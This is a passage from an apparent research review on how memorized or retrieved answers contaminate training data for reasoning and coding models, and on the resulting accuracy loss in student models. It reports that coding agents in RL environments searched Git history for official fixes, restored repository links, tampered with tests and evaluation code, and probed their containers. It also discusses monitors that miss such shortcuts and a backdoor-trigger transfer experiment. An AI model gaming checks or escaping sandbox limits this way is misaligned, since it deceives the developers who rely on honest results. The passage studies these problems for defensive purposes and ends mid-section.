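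To remove questions that resembled their benchmarks, they used two rules. The first calculates a similarity score for each pair of training and benchmark questions,

100 × LCS(s₁, s₂) / max(|s₁|, |s₂|),

where LCS is the length of the longest sequence of characters that occurs in both questions in the same order, not necessarily side by side, and |s| is the length of a question. A score of 75 counts as a match. The second rule looks for any run of 13 tokens that the two questions share. A training question that fails either rule is discarded.

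To tune the rules, Guha and colleagues built a test set of 3,092 benchmark questions, some exact and some altered, and 3,000 original ones. The alterations included extra text around the question, synonyms, renamed variables and changed formatting. The rules missed 12 of the benchmark questions and wrongly removed 1.4% of the original ones.

Removing training questions that also appear in the benchmarks is an effective way to protect the student's scores from copied questions. It doesn't address retrieval by the teacher, because the questions aren't checked against the teacher's own training data. A forum question that appears in no benchmark stays in the dataset even if QwQ-32B was trained on its accepted answer many times.

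Benchmarks do offer a way to estimate how much a model has memorized, because researchers know when their questions became public. Wu and colleagues cut each question off at 60% of its length and counted how often a model reproduced the rest exactly:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
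| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. The drop to zero on the newest benchmarks is strong evidence of memorization, since a model that was just good at guessing how questions end should complete a few of the new ones too. Guessing does play a part when more of the question is visible. Given 80% of the text, Llama completed 10% of the AIME 2025 questions exactly. Age alone doesn't determine what a model has memorized, since Qwen2.5 reproduced almost none of Minerva Math, which dates from 2022.

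A second audit, *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), found the same contrast between Qwen2.5 and Llama. Qwen3 similarly scored high on truncated questions from MATH-500 and AMC but far lower on AIME 2025. This matters for datasets because developers often use Qwen models as teachers.

Exact recall is the clearest case, but a teacher model can also have seen so many problems of one type that it has little left to work out. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) reserves the word "memorization" for near-exact reproduction. It contrasts a model that has seen three word problems in the style of GSM8K with one that has seen 10,000. The first may need to reason through the next question, while the second may complete a familiar pattern. The paper argues that final-answer accuracy can't distinguish these cases. In a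 training dataset, a familiar pattern is much less of a problem than a memorized answer, because a pattern that works on new questions is worth teaching.

### Recall in commercial models

Anthropic found a memorized answer at the end of a faulty calculation when it tested Claude Opus 4.5. It published the trace in the model's system card, the report that accompanies a release. The question, from AIME, asks for the probability that a random subset of the 15 divisors of 2025 is nonempty and has 2025 as its least common multiple. The probability is written as a fraction m/n in lowest terms, and the final answer is m + n.

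The model correctly counted 27,904 suitable subsets out of 32,768. It then subtracted 1 for the empty set, which the count had already excluded. This left the fraction 27,903/32,768, which does not reduce. The last line reads "27903 + 32768 = 237". The real sum is 60,671, but 237 is the right answer to the question. Without the subtraction, the fraction would have been 27,904/32,768, which reduces to 109/128, and 109 + 128 is 237.

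A correctness filter would keep this trace. It is easy to spot only because the calculation went wrong. If the model had not subtracted the 1, it would have looked like an ordinary derivation, even if the 237 still came from memory.

Anthropic tried to keep AIME out of the training data. It removed documents in which more than 40% of the 20-token sequences also occurred in a benchmark, and documents with special strings that mark test material. Reworded AIME questions and official solutions still got through, partly because of differences in formatting.

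In programming, a model can recall the fix for a bug. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 bugs and feature requests from public Python projects, and a model's code must pass tests that the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, could be solved only with a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly require. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2".

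OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to fifteen turns. GPT-5 knew the official fix, and a judge model checked that it had not given too much away. All three models reproduced official fixes or exact wording from the descriptions for some tasks:

- GPT-5.2 gave the new condition in a Django login function after seeing a fragment of the description.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment that the fix had removed from the astronomy library Astropy.
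- Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, reproduced the corrected pattern for valid Django usernames.

The examples show that recall happens in models from three companies, but OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 500 tasks each model remembered. The company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

The GPT-5.2 trace is more faithful than Claude's AIME trace, since it includes what the model remembered. It would still be a poor training example for a student model that was not trained on Django's release notes. That model could learn to add parameters that nobody asked for.

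### How test knowledge reaches a student that never saw the test

A student can also pick up a teacher's memorized knowledge from training data that doesn't contain the questions. Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024), in *Data Laundering*, deliberately trained teachers on the test questions of GPQA. They then trained students on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, by minimizing

L = (1 − α) · L_hard + α · L_soft,

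where L_hard is the student's error against the correct MedMCQA answers, L_soft is the distance between its scores and the teacher's, and α sets the balance between the two. The students never saw a GPQA question.

One student was a two-layer version of BERT, a very small language model. Trained on MedMCQA in the ordinary way, it scored 25.76% on GPQA, about what guessing among four options would give. With a contaminated teacher, it scored 73.94%, close to the 77.3% of OpenAI's o1, then one of the strongest models. Even when the teacher's scores had little weight (α = 0.1), the student reached 48.5%.

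Transfer was stronger when the teacher and student were alike. A two-layer BERT learned less from a twelve-layer teacher, scoring 59.39%. Reading-comprehension questions worked slightly less well than medical ones, which are closer to GPQA in content. A plausible explanation is that matching the teacher's scores on thousands of questions makes the student compute nearly the same function as the teacher, even on questions outside the training set.

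There is less evidence for models that resemble today's student models. Llama students with 1 and 3 billion parameters scored between about 30% and 39% on GPQA after the same procedure. Mansurov, Sakip and Aji don't report how these models score when trained without a contaminated teacher, so the size of the leak is unknown. Their method also requires the teacher's output scores, while a reasoning dataset usually contains only text.

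In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov and colleagues tested whether a model can pass on what it learned from a benchmark through unrelated text. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-4B on benchmark questions, then had these teacher models write answers to general-knowledge questions from the public Dolly collection and sequences of numbers. They trained student models of the same size or smaller on 3,000 examples of one kind or the other. For Qwen3-0.6B, they also trained a control student on text from a teacher without the benchmark training.

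| Benchmark | Training text | Before | Ordinary teacher | Benchmark-trained teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Dolly answers | 26.26% | 26.26% | 31.31% |
| GPQA | Number sequences | 26.26% | 28.28% | 29.80% |
| ARC-Challenge | Dolly answers | 50.00% | 49.23% | 57.25% |
| ARC-Challenge | Number sequences | 50.00% | 47.44% | 56.31% |

Mansurov and colleagues conclude that benchmark knowledge can pass through text with no relevant content. The GPQA results support this only weakly. The test has 198 questions, and the advantage of the benchmark-trained teacher amounts to ten questions with Dolly answers and three with number sequences. Most of the results also come from a single training run.

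The ARC-Challenge differences are larger, but here the teacher trained on the official training questions, not the test. The teacher therefore passed on some general ability with such questions, not leaked answers. Gemma students gained almost nothing on ARC-Challenge. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that the Gemma models were already too good to improve, which is plausible for the larger student, at 89%, but less so for the smaller one, at 78%.

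In the same study, Mansurov and colleagues trained other teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger, such as the word "BadMagic", and to behave normally otherwise. Students trained on these teachers' text refused triggered requests 1.72% of the time on average, slightly less than untrained models. When students were trained to match the teachers' token probabilities instead, refusals reached 85.5% in one setting. Students seem to learn little of a behavior that appears only under a rare condition when they train on text in which that condition never occurs.

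A memorized answer is similarly conditional, since it appears only when someone asks the question. Number sequences therefore probably can't carry many individual answers, and more likely carry a broad shift in how the student handles a type of question.

Memorized answers enter reasoning datasets much more directly, because the teacher model writes about the questions themselves. If the teacher has memorized a solution, the trace contains it, and the student trains on it. The trace can also reach later models if someone publishes it. The AIME material that Anthropic found in its training data included answers that other models had generated.

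## How do looked-up fixes enter the records of coding agents?

A coding agent that can run commands may find a copy of the official fix while it works, so it doesn't have to remember it. Most tasks for training and testing these agents come from bugs that programmers fixed long ago, and the agent can often still access the repaired code.

### How an old repair becomes a task

Most open-source projects track their code with Git, which records each change as a commit. A commit holds a snapshot of the code, a message and a link to the previous commit. A programmer usually proposes a bug fix in a pull request, which the project's maintainers merge if they approve it.

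*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes how to turn a merged pull request into a task. A program separates the fix from its tests, restores the code to its state before the fix, and packages it in a container, an isolated environment with the software needed to run it. The task is valid if the tests fail on the old code and pass once the program adds the fix. The agent gets the old code and a description of the bug, and it earns a reward if its own fix passes the tests.

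Going back to the old code does not delete the newer code. As Gui explains in *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), developers usually copy the project with its whole history and then move back to the chosen commit. A Git branch is only a pointer to a commit, so moving or deleting the branch leaves the commits in storage until a cleanup removes them. The official fix can therefore stay on the agent's disk even when no branch leads to it. Copies may also remain in installed packages, download caches and leftover build files. An agent with internet access can also find the fix on the project's public page.

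Some developers create new bugs instead of reusing old ones. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), the Qwen Team produced about 800,000 tasks for the coding model Qwen3-Coder-Next by inserting bugs into working code. The answer to each task is the code as it was before the bug, so the risk is that an agent looks up the fix in earlier versions of the files, not later ones.

### What developers found during training

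Before training Qwen3-Coder-Next with RL, the Qwen Team took the standard precautions of removing each project's link to its online original and the branches and tags that could lead to later commits. Late in training, the agents began trying to restore the link to GitHub or download the project again. The team believed nobody had reported this behavior before.

The team blocked any command that contained both a link to a code repository and a keyword associated with downloading, and told the agent that the action was prohibited. Cutting off the internet was not practical, because agents need it to install software and read documentation. After inspecting trajectories by hand, the team concluded that the rule had effectively eliminated the lookups.

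RL rewards a copied fix as much as an original one, as it does a recalled answer, so a few successful copies make the agent more likely to try copying again. A rule that matches particular words blocks only the ways of looking up a fix that its developers have thought of.

The Qwen Team's later work suggests that this is a real limitation. For *The Verification Horizon*, the team reviewed the trajectories of another model, Qwen-Turbo, in environments from which it had already removed later commits. It identified seven kinds of suspicious behavior:

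| Behavior | Share of trajectories | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the project's history | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Tampering with the tests | 3.69% | 47.29% |
| Tampering with the evaluation code | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Tailoring the patch to the evaluator | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Retrieving a copy of the solution | 4.32% | 72.34% |
| Looking up the fix externally | 7.03% | 61.69% |
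| All trajectories | – | 59.99% |

The team attributes the first five behaviors in the table to weaknesses in the environment, such as editable tests or leftover history. In the last two, the agent looks for the answer elsewhere, and only these two had above-average pass rates. The team infers that its precautions removed much of the benefit of the other five. But agents may take shortcuts mainly when a task is hard, which would lower the pass rate of every behavior. In that case, retrieving a copy of the solution helps more than the 12-point difference suggests.

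### Lookups among the successful attempts

A correctness filter can make lookups more common in a dataset than they were in the teacher's attempts. Suppose a teacher looks up the answer in a fraction f of its attempts. If those attempts pass the tests with probability s₁ and the others with probability s₂, the share of lookups among the trajectories that pass is

f·s₁ / (f·s₁ + (1 − f)·s₂).

Keeping only the attempts that pass selects more strongly for lookups when the tasks are harder. Suppose a teacher model looks up the answer in 5% of its attempts, and 90% of those pass. If 60% of its other attempts pass, lookups make up 7% of the filtered data. On harder tasks, where only 2% of the other attempts pass, lookups make up 70%.

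Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Maco-RL*, observed this effect while training Qwen models on several kinds of tasks at once. In one kind, the agent had to add a whole feature to a project. A Qwen model failed all eight of its attempts on more than four-fifths of these tasks, but copies of the finished code remained in build folders, package archives and caches. In one early run, agents exploited such copies in 12.33% of all feature trajectories but in 42.84% of those that earned a reward, implying that a trajectory with a lookup was more than five times as likely to earn a reward as one without. Zhang and colleagues then protected the test files and removed the copies they had identified.

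The effect was much smaller for Qwen-Turbo, which passed about 60% of its tasks. Trajectories that retrieved a copy of the solution made up 4.3% of all its attempts and about 5.2% of those that passed.

### Scores with and without the later history

Removing the later commits and testing the same agents again shows how much their scores depended on looking up fixes. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, did this after finding official fixes in the containers of SWE-bench-Multilingual, a benchmark of repair tasks in several programming languages. The code that built the containers had removed later commits from Python projects but not from the others. Some task descriptions also contained pull request numbers, which an agent could use to find the fix.

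Zheng and colleagues ran eight models on 300 tasks before and after the cleanup. Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8.0 percentage points, Kimi 2.6's by 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash's by 2.0. These individual figures are uncertain because each model had only one run in each condition, and the smallest drop is only six tasks. But none of the eight models scored higher after the cleanup, which would be unlikely if the leftover history had made no difference.

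A larger comparison gives more precise results. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, tested models on SWE-Bench-Pro, a harder benchmark of 731 tasks. They ran each model five times without internet access, first with the public containers and then with copies from which they had removed all later history. The table shows a selection of their results:

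| Model | Later history present | Later history removed | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 57.75% | 43.39% | 14.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.45% | 50.58% | 6.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.67% | 50.01% | 3.66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.90% | 56.58% | 3.32 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 51.40% | 49.68% | 1.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.58% | 53.70% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.00% | 54.50% | −0.50 |

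The scores of ten of the 13 closed models tested changed by about a point or less, which is within the normal variation between runs. According to the paper's summary, the leak inflates scores by up to 6.9 points, but the score of Qwen3-Coder-Next, an open model, dropped by twice that. In its own test of this model, the Qwen Team removed branches, tags and links to the online originals and reported 42.7%, which supports the lower score.

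Qwen3-Coder-Next's developers had added the blocking rule during RL. The rule may have stopped lookups in training without removing the model's tendency to attempt them, though Gupta and colleagues did not test where that tendency came from.

A search of the trajectories found that in 5.33% of tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded in a run where it had displayed the exact commit containing the official fix. Its score fell by only 3.32 points when the commit history was removed, so it could apparently have solved some of those tasks anyway. The count excludes indirect leaks, such as a later commit that contains the same edit.

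Gupta and colleagues also instructed four Qwen models to read a file's history before editing it. With the later commits still present, the instruction raised Qwen3.6-27B's score from 51.40% to 66.81%, about 17 points above its score with clean history. Without the instruction, the model had gained little from those commits. A developer could easily give a teacher model the same instruction as sensible debugging advice and fill a dataset with copied fixes.

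The Qwen Team measured lookups in a different way for *The Verification Horizon*. During RL, a monitor checked each trajectory for signs of a lookup, such as a search for the original pull request, and the team reduced the reward when it found one. A reviewing model regularly looked for new shortcuts so that the team could add them to the monitor. These are the averages on three versions of SWE-bench:

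| | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The last row is the sum of the other two. Without the monitor, about two-fifths of the successful trajectories contained a flagged shortcut, and a correctness filter would have kept all of those trajectories. The monitor lowered the overall pass rate by almost eight points but greatly increased the number of tasks solved without a flagged shortcut. The 0.56% is probably an underestimate, because the team measured shortcuts with the same monitor it had trained the model to satisfy.

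### Searching when there is nothing to find

Gui studied whether models look for the answer even when it is not there. The study used 20 tasks from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Gui removed all later commits, blocked the internet and allowed the agents only to read files. Each of nine models attempted every task three times.

Almost all of them looked for the answer. Gui distinguishes three levels of severity:

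- At the lowest level, the agent looks for later commits on other branches or tries to reach the project online.
- At the next, it examines Git's internal storage for commits that no branch leads to.
- At the most serious level, it searches the rest of the disk for a newer copy of the code or for hidden tests, or probes the limits of its container.

The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, whose only recorded match was inspecting installed packages during a task about a faulty build system. Gui considers this inspection ordinary engineering. Two tasks, a correction to an email address and a small addition to the description of an image format, prompted no attempts from any model.

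In one FFmpeg task, GLM-5.3-flash recalled that the project had fixed the bug and tried to download the newer code. When that failed, it searched the local copy for later commits, found none, and wrote, "I'll design the fix from the code analysis." Gui counts what a model remembers from training as honest work, since the knowledge was already in the model. That distinction matters less for a training dataset, because a remembered fix is also a retrieved solution, and the model's statement doesn't show how much of the patch came from memory.

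Gui concludes that models learned these habits in RL environments that leaked the answers. The Qwen Team's experience makes this plausible, but Gui's study did not test it by varying any model's training. The behavior might also come from human examples, because a programmer fixing a Linux bug at work would sensibly check whether someone has already fixed it, even though doing so defeats the purpose of the exercise.

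Models also differ in how often they find an available fix, so the choice of teacher matters. Gupta and colleagues counted successful runs that had displayed the official fix. They found such runs in 4.67% of tasks for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, not far below GPT-5.4, but in only 0.65% for Claude Opus 4.5 and none for Claude Sonnet 4.0 and Grok 4.2. The count covers only the exact commit, so a model that scored zero may still have used the later history.

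### Past history and the future fix

Reading a project's history is a normal part of debugging. Suppose a shop's software started charging the wrong tax in March. A programmer might read the March commit that changed the tax calculation, along with its message, and discover that the change overlooked one case. Anyone working on the bug before it was fixed could have done this, so a patch written this way is a derived solution. If the maintainers fixed the calculation in May, the May commit contains the answer, and a patch copied from it is a retrieved solution.

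An agent may use commits from before the task's starting commit as evidence about the bug, but later commits are off limits because they may contain the fix. For inserted bugs, the original code is off limits too. Gui also considers the agent's intent. An agent that comes across a later commit while listing the whole history has done nothing wrong by this standard, but one that goes looking for the fix has. This is a fair way to judge an agent's conduct. But a patch copied from a fix found by accident is still a retrieved solution, and a developer who wants only derived solutions should remove it.

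A search for particular commands can't separate cheating from actions that only look suspicious. In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) checked for cheating in two stages while training a small coding agent. First, a pattern search flagged the 21.3% of trajectories in which the agent had done something suspicious, such as inspecting commits or editing test files. Three language models then judged the trajectories, and a majority vote confirmed an attempt to cheat in 2.5% of all trajectories. Most of these were attempts to weaken the tests, and none succeeded, because the environment blocked them.

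The judges agreed in 93% of cases, and their agreement beyond chance was 0.746 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This is good but leaves room for error, and language models can agree on a wrong answer. Still, a developer who discarded every flagged trajectory would have lost many examples of legitimate debugging.

### When the lookup disappears from the record

A full trajectory includes the lookup command, the later commit it displayed, and the patch that followed. A reader can check for a lookup by comparing the commit's date with the start of the task, or its contents with the patch. Although the agent retrieved the solution, the full trajectory is a fairly faithful record of how it did so.

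If the developer keeps only the bug description, the patch and a short rationale, the record no longer shows whether the agent looked up the fix. For example, an agent might copy the May repair from the tax example and then write, "The calculation ignores exempt items, so I added a check for them." This may describe the bug accurately, and the patch passes the tests. But the agent could have written the same sentence after an hour of debugging or after reading the maintainers' commit message.

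Intermediate formats lose part of the evidence that a fix was looked up. If a developer deletes command outputs to save space, the record still shows a search for later commits but not its result. Gupta and colleagues' software cuts the middle out of long outputs, and Kim and colleagues tested a system that replaces earlier parts of a trajectory with a summary when the text gets too long. Either method could remove the fix from the stored text but leave the patch that copies it.

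A student model also learns different things from the two formats. Kim and colleagues keep command outputs in the context during training but train the model to produce only its own reasoning, answers and commands. Under the same rule, a student trained on a full trajectory with a lookup would be trained to search for the fix and copy it, while a student trained on the shortened record would be trained to write the fix without a source, as if it had worked it out from the description alone.

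Keeping the full trajectory helps only if someone examines it. For an early stage of training Qwen3-Coder-Next, the Qwen Team collected trajectories from a larger Qwen model in six agent frameworks. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* says the filters removed trajectories that failed the task, lacked a proper ending or contained malformed commands. It doesn't mention removing trajectories for lookups. The precautions in the task environments may have prevented many lookups, but a trajectory with a successful one would have passed all three checks.

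Agents that search the web to answer questions present a similar problem, because while looking for evidence they may find a page where someone has posted a test question with its answer. The page's date is less useful here, because finding information is the task. An agent can legitimately cite the source where the answer first appeared, but not copy from a posted answer key. A full trajectory would contain the page's address, but a dataset that keeps only the question, a rationale and the answer would omit it.

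## How much accuracy does a student lose?

Lee and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether retrieved solutions harm a student model. They trained two students on correct solutions to the same problems. The teacher had the answers in its prompt when it wrote one student's solutions, but not the other's. The experiment therefore doesn't measure the effect of answers that a teacher remembers or looks up.

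### One change to the pipeline

Lee and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, as both teacher and student. They took mathematics problems from a larger training collection that shares no problems with MATH-500, their main test. For each problem, the model wrote two traces when asked only to solve it, and two more when given the correct answer and asked for the reasoning that reaches it. Lee and colleagues applied the same correctness filter to both kinds and kept the first correct trace of each. They kept only problems that had a correct trace of both kinds, which left 935 problems and two datasets that differ only in how the teacher wrote the traces.

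They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3-8B on each dataset, with only the question as input. Training made one pass through the data in batches of 48, or about 20 weight updates. The scores below are averages over three training runs, and the last column is calculated from the others.

| Test | Answer-blind traces | Answer-shown traces | Loss in points | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
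| GSM8K | 95.4% | 90.5% | 4.9 | 5% |
| MATH-500 | 95.1% | 78.9% | 16.2 | 17% |
| MATH-500, two hardest levels | 92.6% | 72.5% | 20.1 | 22% |
| Minerva Math | 48.7% | 38.5% | 10.2 | 21% |
| AIME 2024–2025 | 71.7% | 44.4% | 27.2 | 38% |

The loss grows with difficulty, from grade-school word problems to competition questions. On Minerva Math, the loss in percentage points is smaller than its difficulty would suggest because the answer-blind student also got fewer questions right there, which left less accuracy to lose.

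The MATH-500 result is very stable, with a gap of 15.6 to 16.6 points across all three runs. In one run, the answer-blind student solved 86 questions that the other student missed, and missed 8 that the other solved. AIME has only 60 questions over the two years, and the answer-blind student's score ranged from 65% to 75%, though the gap stayed between 26.7 and 28.3 points. Qwen3 may well have memorized some of the test questions, as Qwen2.5 did, but both students started from the same weights, so this can't explain the difference between them.

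Answer-blind training barely changed the model's accuracy. Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before fine-tuning. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists the original model at 76.0% on AIME 2024, and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists it at 67.3% on AIME 2025. The average of these two scores is about 71.7%, the same as the answer-blind student's score.

This is roughly what the mathematics of fine-tuning predicts. Each update follows the gradient of log π(s | q), the direction that makes trace s more probable for question q. If the traces are random samples from the model π itself, these directions cancel out on average:

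E[∇ log π(s | q)] = Σ π(s | q) · ∇ log π(s | q) = ∇ Σ π(s | q) = ∇ 1 = 0,

where the sums run over all possible traces. The correctness filter and the sampling settings disturb this balance a little. Answer-shown traces come from a different distribution, so their updates don't cancel and they pull the model toward a different way of writing. The 16 points are therefore damage to an ability that the student already had.

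### Shorter traces are not the cause

Traces written with the answer in view had a median reasoning length of 18,200 characters, compared with 24,700 for answer-blind traces. The answer-shown trace was shorter for 732 of the 935 problems. A student trained on shorter traces might do worse simply because it stops reasoning too early.

Lee and colleagues tested whether shorter traces caused the damage by cutting each answer-blind trace to the length of its answer-shown counterpart and training another student on the cut traces. That student scored 95.0% on MATH-500, almost the same as the student trained on the full traces, so shortening the traces wasn't enough to cause the damage. The comparison is slightly uneven because many of the cut traces must end before the solution does, whereas the answer-shown traces are short but complete. But this should make the cut traces worse training data,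 and they still did no harm.

The length difference also reversed when the students solved MATH-500 problems. The answer-shown student wrote 17,882 characters on average, and the answer-blind student wrote 13,884. If the answer-shown student had learned to be brief, it would have written less.

### Stating the answer first

Lee and colleagues looked for the cause by measuring where the final answer first appears in a trace. About 47% of the answer-shown traces stated it within the first fifth of the reasoning, compared with 26% of the answer-blind ones. The difference was larger within the first 5% of the text, where 42% of the answer-shown traces gave the answer but only 13% of the answer-blind ones did.

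An answer can appear early in a trace without having been retrieved. A model may solve an easy problem in a few lines and spend the rest of the trace checking, or the answer may be a small number that turns up in the reasoning by chance. These cases probably account for much of the 26%.

To see whether the early answers did the damage, Lee and colleagues divided the 935 problems into the 438 whose answer-shown trace stated the answer early and the 497 whose trace did not. They trained separate students on the answer-shown traces from each group and, as a control, on the answer-blind traces for the same problems. These are the MATH-500 scores from one set of runs:

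| Traces used for training | 438 problems with an early answer | 497 problems without |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-blind | 94.0% | 94.8% |
| Answer-shown | 64.2% | 86.2% |

The answer-blind students did about equally well, so the two groups of problems are equally good for training. The answer-shown traces with an early answer lowered accuracy by almost 30 points, and the rest lowered it by 8.6. In two more runs, the difference was smaller but still clear, and the early group's student scored 13 and 18 points below the other. The traces with an early answer were longer, which works against this result.

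In the control group, 49% of the answer-blind traces for the 438 problems also stated the answer early, yet the student trained on them lost almost no accuracy. Stating the answer early seems harmless when the model found it by itself. When the answer is in the prompt, the model can state it before doing any work, and a student can copy this habit only by guessing. Lee and colleagues also found that removing the line with the early answer restored most of the lost accuracy.

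The students' own answers also fit this account, but less clearly. On MATH-500, where neither student saw the answer, the answer-first rate was 48.7% for the answer-shown student and 36.5% for the answer-blind student. When both answered correctly, the rates were 45.4% and 35.6%. Part of this gap comes from trace length, because the first fifth of a longer trace contains more text. When Lee and colleagues instead looked for early answers within a fixed number of characters, the difference on matched questions shrank to between 2.3 and 4.4 points.

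In 74% of the traces that ended in a wrong answer, the answer-shown student had stated that answer within the first fifth of the trace. The student seems to guess and then justify the guess, although some questions may also be easy to get wrong quickly.

Many of the other failures had no final answer. In one run, 42 of the answer-shown student's 500 traces lacked a complete reasoning section or a readable answer, compared with 4 for the answer-blind student. The student trained only on traces with an early answer did worst, giving no readable answer to 15.4% of the questions. This may happen because a student that starts from a wrong guess can't make the steps agree with it and keeps trying.

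Allowing longer responses doesn't close the gap. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy at different response-length limits and found that the gap was widest at about 8,000 tokens and still about 16 points at 32,000. Among the questions that both students finished, the answer-shown student scored between 7.3 and 9.5 points lower. The loss therefore comes from both unfinished traces and worse reasoning in the finished ones.

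### Code and multiple-choice questions

For programming, Lee and colleagues built 379 matched pairs of traces from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. The answer shown to the teacher was a reference solution, and the filter ran the tests. On the MBPP+ test set, the answer-blind student passed 68.3% of the problems and the answer-shown student passed 58.8%. On HumanEval+, another set of short programming problems, they passed 72.8% and 63.6%, respectively.

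These results are less certain than the mathematical ones. The MBPP+ gap varied from 5.3 to 11.9 points between runs, and the HumanEval+ gap is only 1.6 times its standard error, so chance could explain it. But the traces show the same pattern. An exact fragment of the reference solution appeared somewhere in the reasoning of 92.1% of the answer-shown traces. It appeared within the first fifth of the reasoning in 13.0% of them, compared with 1.3% of the answer-blind traces. Cutting the answer-blind traces to the same length made no difference here either.

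Lee and colleagues found no loss on multiple-choice tests. On GPQA-Diamond, the answer-blind student scored 37.6% and the answer-shown student scored 40.2%. On part of MMLU, they scored 54.8% and 54.0%, respectively. Lee and colleagues explain that these tests require choosing an option and need little derivation.

That explanation is doubtful for GPQA-Diamond. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Qwen3-8B scores 62.0% on it when it reasons at length and 39.3% when it doesn't, so derivation helps substantially. In Lee and colleagues' test, the untrained model scored 41.9%, close to its score without reasoning. If the test setup kept the models from benefiting from their reasoning, the test could not have detected damage to that reasoning.

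A student's reasoning can also get worse while its score stays the same. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* compared a medical model before and after distillation on 784 questions that both versions answered correctly. Of the steps that received a clear verdict, 22.1% were wrong before distillation and 37.5% after. The audit didn't isolate the effect of shown answers, but it is a good reason to check the steps before concluding that a student is unharmed.

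### Other students and other teachers

Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with seven more reasoning models, each trained on its own traces. The table gives MATH-500 scores. "DS" marks models that DeepSeek distilled from R1.

| Model | Before training | Answer-blind | Answer-shown | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 92.6% | 89.6% | 59.8% | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.0% | 94.0% | 64.8% | 29.2 |
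| Nemotron-8B | 95.4% | 92.2% | 74.6% | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.2% | 95.1% | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 94.4% | 94.8% | 82.6% | 12.2 |
| DS-Qwen-14B | 88.2% | 92.2% | 83.4% | 8.8 |
| DS-Qwen-7B | 79.6% | 89.7% | 82.4% | 7.3 |
| DS-Llama-8B | 77.8% | 65.8% | 64.6% | 1.2 |

The answer-shown student was less accurate in every comparison. Only the Qwen3-8B and DS-Qwen-7B rows average three runs, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain for the other models. The models that lost the most accuracy tended to have the largest rise in answer-first rate when they saw the answer, so a developer can measure that rise to estimate the loss before training.

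DS-Llama-8B is the exception, with almost no penalty. Seeing the answer didn't change its answer-first rate, which fits the proposed mechanism. But both kinds of training lowered this model's accuracy by at least 12 points, so something else in the recipe harmed it, and a small additional loss would be hard to detect. Lee and colleagues also tried Phi-4-reasoning but excluded it because both versions fell below 5% after training, mostly by repeating themselves until they reached the output limit.

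The table also shows that answer-blind training clearly improved only DS-Qwen-7B and DS-Qwen-14B, which started with lower scores. For the other models, it preserved or reduced the original score. Even answer-shown traces raised DS-Qwen-7B's score by almost three points, so a developer who compared that student only with the original model might not notice that answer-blind traces would have raised it by ten.

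In these tests each model learned from its own traces, so the damage could come from the teacher's data or from a weakness in the student. Lee and colleagues separated the two by training one model on another's traces. Qwen3-8B scored 94.0% with Nemotron-8B's answer-blind traces and 79.2% with its answer-shown ones. With GLM-Z1-9B as the teacher, the scores were 93.0% and 82.8%. The damage therefore comes mainly from the data. Length may account for about a fifth of the gap with GLM-Z1-9B, because cutting that model's answer-blind traces to length lowered the 93.0% to 90.9%.

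The evidence is weaker for a smaller student. Qwen3-1.7B, trained on Qwen3-8B's traces, averaged 85.7% with answer-blind traces and 78.9% with answer-shown ones, but the gap varied widely across the three runs (16.8, −0.2 and 4.0 points). Both averages are below the 92.6% the model scored before training.

Experiments that use the same model as teacher and student reveal little about the effect of memorized answers, because both have memorized the same ones. If Qwen3-8B recalled some of the 935 answers, the answer-blind dataset contains those retrieved solutions, and a student with the same memory could follow them without guessing, while a different student might not. The smaller model may have lost accuracy from answer-blind traces partly for this reason, but imitating a larger model's style could equally explain the loss, and no experiment has separated the two.

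### A larger drop with more than one cause

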